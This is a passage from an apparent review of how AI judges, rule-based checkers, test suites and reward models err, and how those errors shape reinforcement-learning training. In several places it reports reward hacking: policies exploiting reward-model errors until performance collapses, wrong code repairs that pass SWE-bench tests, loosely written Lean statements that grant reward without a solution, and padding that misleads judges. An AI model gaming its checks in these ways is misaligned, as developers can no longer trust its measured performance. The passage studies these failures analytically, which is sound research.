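Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with experts' verdicts on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers; JudgeBench, with 350 items where correctness is objective; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. They set the temperature to zero and switched off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so the same models might do better in ordinary use.

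| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6% | 0.46 | 86.4% | 0.72 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 80.4% | 0.58 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 0.057 |
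| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 | 0.192 |

The 21 judges performed similarly on MT-Bench, where they agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Their kappas varied more on JudgeBench, from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where it did only modestly better than chance. The two benchmarks measure different things, and a judge may share people's taste in chatbot answers without being able to tell which of two solutions is correct.

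On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. Norman and colleagues' estimate of chance agreement is too low to explain this gap, although they attribute it to chance. They put chance agreement at about one third, because a verdict can favor either answer or be a tie. At that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the best judge's 0.51. A likelier explanation is that their agreement figure leaves out the pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa includes them. Picking a winner in a tied pair would then lower a judge's kappa but not its agreement figure. On the other two benchmarks, kappa is fairly close to what correcting for chance would predict.

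### Consistent judges can be wrong

Norman and colleagues also ran 16 of the judges three to five times on the same items. Test–retest reliability, which is 1 when a judge always repeats its verdicts, averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. The judges ran at temperature 0, so these figures are close to the best case. Earlier studies they cite found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but sometimes only 70% at temperature 1.

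Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992, but it also had the largest position bias and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing every pair in both orders and recording how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. Qwen's position bias was 0.192, so the first position won either 69% or 31% of the time.

Position bias varies a lot even within one company's models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a position bias score of 0.125, with a test–retest reliability of 0.988, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002. Position bias also depends on the task. When the order of the answers was reversed, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench. Judges probably rely on position when the better answer is hard to identify. Claude Opus 4.6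 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on JudgeBench, changed their verdicts less often there than on MT-Bench.

Developers can have an AI judge compare each pair of responses in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of judgments and gives no preference for the pairs the judge was least sure about.

The evidence on length bias is less clear. Norman and colleagues found that, for every judge, the correlation between the difference in two answers' length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011. They conclude that length bias has shrunk a great deal since 2023, at least for comparisons under a single set of instructions. But a correlation so close to zero is odd, because if longer answers in MT-Bench are even slightly better on average, a good judge should favour them slightly. The measure may therefore be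 missing something. It also can't show how a judge reacts to deliberate padding, which misled the small judge in the BabelJudge trial in up to a quarter of cases. A model in training could produce such padding even if ordinary chatbot answers contain little of it.

### Many judges accept too much

Many AI judges are lenient when they accept or reject a single answer, which is a different task from choosing between two. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Taken together, the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

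Models that wrote good feedback weren't necessarily good at judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in head-to-head rankings, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but it also rejected the largest share of valid feedback, about 16%. The judges rarely objected, so their objections were informative. When Ahmed and colleagues used a majority vote to estimate how much of each model's feedback was valid, their worst estimate was off by 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected cut the largest error to 2.8%.

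AI judges can accept answers that contain no solution. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers submitted only single symbols or stock openings, such as a phrase announcing that reasoning will follow. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Because these rates are for answers with no solution, they overstate how often the judges err on ordinary answers.

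A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers and how hard the problems are. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, whose mistakes are presumably harder to spot. The same judge rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter.

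Some judges are too strict. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, gave eight judges 624 claims from one long report, each with a cited source. The researchers had altered about 60% of the report's claims, for example by changing dates or reversing cause and effect. The judges caught most of these edits, from about 86% of the subtlest kinds to nearly all of the negations. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources supported.

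The instructions probably explain much of this strictness. Leung and colleagues told the judges to fail a claim if the source contradicted it, omitted it or left it unverifiable. A judge that overlooks the relevant sentence on a long page will therefore reject a good citation. A weakness of the trusted labels is that six AI judges proposed them before a person reviewed them, and two of those six were also among the eight being tested.

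### Rule-based checkers reject right answers

A mathematics checker has to recognise a correct answer in any form the model writes it. "3 hours" equals "180 minutes", and 90° equals 0.5π, but a program will miss these matches unless someone has written a rule for them.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's labels as the reference, and these matched human labels almost perfectly on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the difficult dataset Skywork-OR1. On general science questions, one checker accepted just 47% of right answers.

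The 99% is the checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. To turn it into a false positive rate, we need to know how many of all the answers were right. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 were. The checkers would then accept 602 of those and about six of the 300 wrong ones. Their false positive rate would be 2% and their false negative rate 14%.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected more correct answers when a stronger model wrote them. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers more often take forms that the rules don't cover. A checker that worked well early in training may therefore reject a growing share of correct answers as the model improves.

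The TinyV project audited answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that over 38% of them were right. This widely repeated figure is easy to misread as a false negative rate, which is the share of right answers that a checker rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a 38% rate to illustrate false negatives. The share of rejections that are mistakes also depends on how often the learner is right. If a checker rejects 14% of right answers and every wrong one, about 25% of its rejections are mistakes when the learner is right 70% of the time, but only about 6% are when the learner is right 30% of the time. In Huang, Zeng and colleagues' data, roughly 17% of the answers that one checker rejected were right.

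A checker's configuration also greatly affects which answers it accepts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the audit *Where the Verifier Fails* compared four configurations of common checkers and found that they accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have been able to handle. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, which is consistent with a tolerance of one part in 10,000.

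These failures tend to cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight attempts at the same problem, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always occurred together. An awkwardly written reference answer could cause this, since the checker would reject every right answer to that question. Differences in difficulty between problems may also explain part of the correlation.

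### Tests accept wrong programs

A test suite misses any fault that its inputs don't expose. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success rates on HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, fell by up to 19% to 29% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. For MBPP, a similar set, the original tests had accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended version rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of that 15.3% were wrong, so the extended tests also rejected correct programs.

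In SWE-bench Verified, a set of larger programming tasks that involve repairing real software, an automated attacker searched for repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of sampled tasks, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures are shares of tasks with an exploitable gap in their tests, and don't measure how often an ordinary wrong repair would pass.

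Even a proof checker can't establish that a formal statement expresses the intended problem. Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can verify, establishes only that a proof proves the statement it was given. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that recorded 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were so loosely written that they were trivially true, so a model could earn reward without solving the intended problem. Others were impossible to prove, so a model could earn no reward whatever it did.

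### When the reference answer is wrong

An automatic checker that compares answers accurately will still give wrong grades if the reference answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of grades for individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Annotation errors were found in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask a model to turn a question into a database query.

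A wrong reference answer causes a checker to reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. If the answer to a problem is 12 but the key says 15, the checker will reject every correct solution and accept any that arrives at 15. For most problems, the false rejections should outnumber the false acceptances, because an incorrect solution could arrive at almost any number. That changes if 15 is the result of an easy mistake that the model being trained also makes.

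Wrong reference answers also distort the measurement of other errors. In one study, researchers collected answers that a checker had marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels. On review, 16.4% of them were correct, either because the reference answers were incomplete or because the checker had not recognized a correct answer written in a different form. Anyone who evaluates a judge against such reference answers will count some of its correct verdicts as mistakes.

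### What decides the direction of error

The table compares graders for which both error rates are known. The first three rows come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the fourth from Ahmed and colleagues, and the last two from Leung and colleagues. The approximate figures are inferred from the scores Leung and colleagues published. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Grader and task | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
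|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as checker, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| 14 judges, feedback on programs | under 4% | over 75% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, support for citations | 18% | about 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, support for citations | 47% | about 2% |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader is too strict or too lenient depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model. A rule that looks for a match with a reference rejects correct answers it doesn't recognise, while a test suite accepts wrong answers whose faults it doesn't catch. Rules also become too lenient if they check only a by-product of the right answer. On one set of logic puzzles, models were supposed to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker looked only at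 how they classified the examples, so it accepted answers that simply listed the classifications.

How a check is written can reverse the direction in which it usually errs. When language models wrote new tests to close gaps in existing suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution, replacing false positives with false negatives. The citation judges seem to show the same effect, since a prompt telling them to fail anything unverifiable makes failure the default. Developers who rewrite a judge's prompt or add tests to a suite will therefore need to measure both error rates again.

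## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, expecting a more accurate one to train a better policy. This is roughly true when the differences in accuracy are large. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while judges at 92% or more improved it. But among reasonably good sources of reward, accuracy predicts little about how good the trained policy will be.

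### How developers fit and score a reward model

The formula given earlier, which turns the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that an annotator prefers one of them, is the Bradley–Terry model. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this model by minimising the average, over all pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, of

loss = log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score))

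The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two. If annotators pick the same one of two similar answers three times out of four, the average loss is lowest when that answer leads by about 1.1 points, because a gap of that size predicts a 75% preference. The size of the gap therefore reflects how strongly people prefer one answer.

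Benchmark results mostly don't reflect how far apart a reward model's scores are. The usual metric is ranking accuracy, the share of test items where the reward model scores the better answer highest, so a margin of a thousandth of a point counts as much as a margin of five points. Each item in the original RewardBench has two answers, so guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one right answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25% on those prompts. Leading reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

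Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They first tested best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. In this test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

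They also used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 did about equally well, raising the policy's average to around 60. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped because of the policy they were paired with.

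### Reward variance

Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, because it picks the highest-scoring answer. The gaps between scores also matter in reinforcement learning, because they determine how strongly each update changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around this difference.

Their central quantity is reward variance. For a given prompt and policy, it is

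variance = average of (score − average score)²

where both averages are over answers sampled from the policy. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled answers. An answer that the policy almost never writes contributes almost nothing, however unusual its score. Multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100, so reward models have to be put on a common scale before anyone compares their variances.

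Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is calculated for the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and the policy's architecture. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Because the bound gives only a minimum time, high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

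Training raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, their probabilities change little at each step, so training starts slowly. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, which rules out a rapid acceleration later.

This invented example has three answers. Both reward models score answers from −1 to 1, but the "flat" model uses most of that range on answers outside these three, which this policy hardly ever writes.

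| | Chance of being written | True reward | Flat model's score | Spread model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 20% | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Weak answer | 40% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Poor answer | 40% | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.2 |

The flat model ranks all three pairs correctly. The spread model ranks the weak and poor answers in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 67%. But its reward variance is 0.138, compared with 0.0014 for the flat model.

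In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to e^logit. An update adds to each logit

learning rate × the answer's probability × (its score − the average score)

The spread model's average score is 0.28. With a learning rate of 1, the good answer's logit goes up by 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144. The flat model's average is 0.028, so the same logit goes up by only 0.0144. After one update, the good answer has a probability of 23.7% under the spread model and 20.3% under the flat one. The average true reward rises from 0.28 to 0.310 with the spread model and to 0.283 with the flat one. The spread model is less accurate, but it produces nearly nine times as much improvement, and its mistake about the two worse answers does little harm.

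GRPO would erase the flat model's disadvantage in this example, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and the flat model's scores are the true rewards divided by ten. Razin and colleagues say that the implications of their theory carry over to GRPO in practice, but they ran GRPO with publicly available reward models, not with one they had deliberately flattened. A reward model that shrinks every gap by the same factor is therefore probably less of a concern for developers who use GRPO.

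Razin and colleagues also prove that, for the same simple kind of policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one works quickly. The inaccurate model gives one good answer a high score and may rank all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it could correctly rank only the 999 of 499,500 pairs that include the good answer, for an accuracy of 0.2%. The policy still learns to write the good answer if it already writes it sometimes.

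### Comparing accuracy with variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward because collecting human preferences would have been expensive. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from Pythia's own answers rather than from other models' answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order.

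| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. Training on the flattened model was much slower than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score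 faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the flattened one has a large influence on them. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the other five in the same order, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The flattened model shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it is an artificial case, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often an ordinarily trained reward model would be both accurate and flat.

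The reward model trained entirely on other models' answers had the highest UltraFeedback accuracy of the five (the table's last column), so a developer choosing by that measure would have picked it. But it had the lowest accuracy on the answers it would actually have to score.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may eventually fall, as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. A reward model that does better in a short run can therefore do worse in a long one.

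### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Variance describes the scores as a whole, while Shang and colleagues look at individual errors and ask which answers gain probability because of them. They classify each error as harmful, benign or beneficial, using the same kind of update as in the example above. Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact updates and a simplified policy.

A reward model's errors on improbable answers are benign, because the push that training gives an answer is multiplied by that answer's probability. This result depends on how long training lasts, since the bound on the damage weakens over time.

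Errors on answers that score below the policy's average are usually benign too. Suppose the average score is 0.5, and a bad answer that deserves −1 gets 0.3. The answer loses probability with either score, but more slowly with 0.3. The main exception is a wrongly low score on the best available answer, because training then pushes the policy away from that answer. Errors can also cause harm if the policy treats a bad answer as similar to a highly rewarded one, because raising the probability of the highly rewarded answer then raises the probability of the bad one.

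An error can be beneficial when it lowers the score of a mediocre answer that the policy writes often. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and everything else −1. Suppose the policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is then −0.44, and the pushes are

best: 0.01 × (1 + 0.44) ≈ 0.014

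mediocre: 0.30 × (0.8 + 0.44) ≈ 0.37

Training pushes the policy toward the mediocre answer about 26 times as strongly as toward the best one, although the mediocre answer earns a lower reward. As the policy gives the mediocre answer more often, the average reward approaches 0.8, and the best answer's advantage shrinks to about 0.2. The policy then stays near the mediocre answer for a long time, because nearly every attempt gets the same reward.

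Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best answer scores above it. Its push is 0.01 × 1.98 ≈ 0.02, which is small, but no other answer is being reinforced. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The policy must still write the best answer occasionally for training to reinforce it. If the mediocre answer is similar enough to the best one, learning the mediocre answer may help the policy learn the best one, so the error may bring no benefit.

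The same mechanism makes some moderate errors harmful. If a bad but common answer gets a fairly high score, the policy can get stuck on it, which slows training, even though the best answer scores higher.

Partial credit can have this effect. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine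 which reward works.

### Can a better accuracy measure predict the result?

Shang and colleagues used their classification to adjust ranking accuracy. Suppose a reward model gives the better of two answers 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy first compares the worse answer's score with the average score of the policy's own answers. If that average is 0.5, training will probably push the policy away from both answers, so the mistake doesn't count. The mistake does count if the average is 0.1.

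They trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and compared harm-aware accuracy with ordinary accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true reward. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to produce a gain closer to the best achievable with any of the reward models. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable answers didn't consistently help, which suggests that such comparisons are not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts the gain so poorly.

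Part of the difficulty may be that the measure still weights every counted mistake equally. It also can't reliably identify a beneficial error, because that requires knowing the true reward and not just which answer people preferred. In these experiments ArmoRM again served as the true reward, but the pattern was similar when a different reward model took that role and when a GPT model judged the results.

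Other researchers have tried to build benchmarks that better predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training, so it proposed a new benchmark checked against training runs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit personal preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Malik and colleagues' results show, however, that a benchmark that predicts best-of-N results well may not predict reinforcement learning results well.

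### Cases where offline accuracy misled

*xVerify* (2025) introduced a family of language models trained to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. On a varied test set, the 7-billion-parameter version was 97.5% accurate, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a rule-based checker. Both then provided the rewards for training two policies.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with Math-Verify | Trained with xVerify |
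|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 60.4% | 61.2% |

A lead of more than 30 points in accuracy produced a gain of 0.8 points for each policy. *xVerify* attributes the small difference to the experiment's limited scale and the policies' limited capacity. The type of error probably matters too. Much of Math-Verify's low accuracy came from rejecting correct answers in formats it was not built for, and on classification questions it accepted almost none of the correct answers. A policy can adapt to this. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their final answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Math-Verify's accuracy on the trained policies' answers was therefore probably well above 65.9%.

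A more accurate checker can matter much more when changing the format won't solve the problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with Math-Verify and with two model-based checkers. The choice of checker mattered a lot on problems whose answers are hard to compare by rule. On 168 test answers, Math-Verify agreed with the trusted labels 6% of the time, while the language model GPT-OSS-120B agreed 95% of the time. The 6% exaggerates the difference, because the researchers picked answers on which Math-Verify disagreed with another strong judge.

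A less accurate source of reward can even train a better model than a more accurate one. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes a list of yes/no requirements for each instruction, such as whether a translation is in Spanish. A judge then scores an answer on each requirement, with help from small programs for requirements that a rule can check. On RewardBench, this checklist judge was less accurate than Skywork-27B, a leading reward model, on both safety questions (71% against 93%) and reasoning questions (89% against 98%).

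Each source labelled pairs of answers, which were used to train a policy with DPO. Only the checklist judge improved the policy on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests detailed instructions, it raised the share of answers satisfying every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%, whereas Skywork lowered it to 69.5%. Using the same judge to give a score without a checklist lowered it to 70.3%, so the checklist made a real difference. But on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Skywork raised the win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for the checklist judge, so the better source depends on what the policy is for.

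One example from the study suggests why Skywork's accuracy didn't help with instructions. The policy was asked for a sentence containing the word "dense" and wrote two acceptable ones. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. A large gap between two equally good answers teaches the policy an arbitrary preference for certain wording, so high reward variance is useful only if it reflects differences in quality. One part of RewardBench 2 tests for this problem by checking whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right answers.

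Reward models with similar accuracy can also have very different weaknesses. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two reward models that had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving. The other's performance collapsed because it had learned to exploit its reward model's errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a milder case, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer and longer answers while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The larger model also trained better policies for chat and mathematics, but for code the difference was less than one point. RewardBench scores tended to rise with the general quality of the reward models, but a higher score didn't reliably mean a better policy.

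### The same reward model with a different learner

Since reward variance depends on which answers the policy produces, a reward model can train one policy well and another poorly. Razin and colleagues prove this for simple policies that start with the same average true reward. For example, a prompt might have two excellent answers, with one reward model scoring only the first highly and another scoring only the second highly. A policy that already produces the first answer fairly often will learn quickly from the first reward model but almost nothing from the second, which gives nearly all of that policy's answers the same low score.

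They also trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No single reward model was best for all the policies, and the most accurate one was not necessarily the most effective. The lowest-scoring reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward, because it was too inaccurate.

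The pairing also explains why some high-scoring reward models barely helped in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments. Their policy was a version of Tulu 3, and results fell sharply when the reward model had been built from a different model, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The same reward models still did well at best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leaderboard's top reward model to their own model and data, rather than just download that reward model.

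Before a full training run, developers can sample answers from their own policy and measure how accurately each candidate reward model ranks them and how widely its scores vary. Shang and colleagues point out that this takes little compute compared with training, and that the same samples can be used for every candidate. The measurements describe only the starting policy, however, so developers need to recheck both accuracy and variance as the policy's answers change.

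## How much random error can training absorb, and can it be corrected?

Random errors are the easiest kind to analyse because the policy can't learn to trigger or avoid them. If a checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right, their effect on the average update depends largely on how often the checker accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

### Noise shrinks the signal

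The formula behind the pass-rate correction also applies to rewards. A right answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so

average reward = FPR + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Cai and colleagues derive this relationship for RLVR.

Suppose the FPR is 0.1 and the FNR is 0.2. Wrong answers then receive an average reward of 0.1 and right answers 0.8, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the 0.1 that every answer gets regardless of quality but keeps the gap of 0.7. A perfect checker would give a gap of 1, so the average update still points in the right direction but is smaller.

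If J is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the policy has nothing to learn from. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise changes too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is then

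gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of answers that the checker accepts. If half of the policy's answers are right, the checker above reduces the gap from 2 to 1.41, a loss of about 30%. If only 5% are right, the gap falls from 4.59 to 2.05, a loss of 55%. False positives do more damage there because they add a lot of spread to rewards that should nearly all be zero.

Rad and colleagues then model how the policy's share of wrong answers, p, changes during training:

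rate of change of p = −learning rate × gap × p²(1 − p)²

Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, p falls towards zero and noise affects only how long this takes.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with different amounts of noise in the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

### Flipping 40% of the rewards

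In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. Reversing the rewards for 40% of questions gives a J of only 0.2, but the model's MATH-500 score still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

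The model is probably less tolerant of noise than these results suggest. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding it only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", whether or not its answer was correct. Its score peaked at 70.2%, then declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Most of the climb from 5% therefore didn't require any information about correctness. The peak score was 5.6 points higher with correct rewards than with phrase rewards, and only 1.8 points higher when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions.

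Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, and Llama also did worse than Qwen without noise.

The same researchers trained Qwen on open-ended questions using reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, but the one trained with a 65% accurate model by 25%. Lower accuracy may not be the only reason for these gaps, because the variance of the reward model's scores also fell from 0.19 for the best model to 0.07 for the worst, and Razin and colleagues' theory links low variance to slow learning. A reward model's errors are also unlikely to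 be purely random.

### Errors that hit a whole group do less harm

Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips on individual answers to do little more than slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of flip and found the opposite. They trained models on 374 short programming problems, each with three unit tests, and corrupted 10% of the test results in four ways. The table gives the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems at the end of training, minus a small penalty for badly formatted answers.

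| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All the results for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

When every reward in a group flips, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If this happens to 10% of groups and the rest are unaffected, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one, which is also the value of J.

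Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers affects many more groups than flipping whole groups does, since 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one flipped reward. If one of the eight answers is right, its advantage should be 2.65, but it averages 2.12 when whole groups are flipped and 1.86 when individual answers are. J is the same in both cases, but a false positive elsewhere in the group reduces the right answer's advantage even when the checker grades that answer correctly.

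Plesner and colleagues then varied how often whole groups flipped. For Qwen3 8B, the average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of the clean result up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%, then fell substantially at 40%. These results are uncertain because most comparisons in the table rest on one or two runs. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The penalty for badly formatted answers also stayed correct throughout, so the policy always had one reliable signal.

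### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

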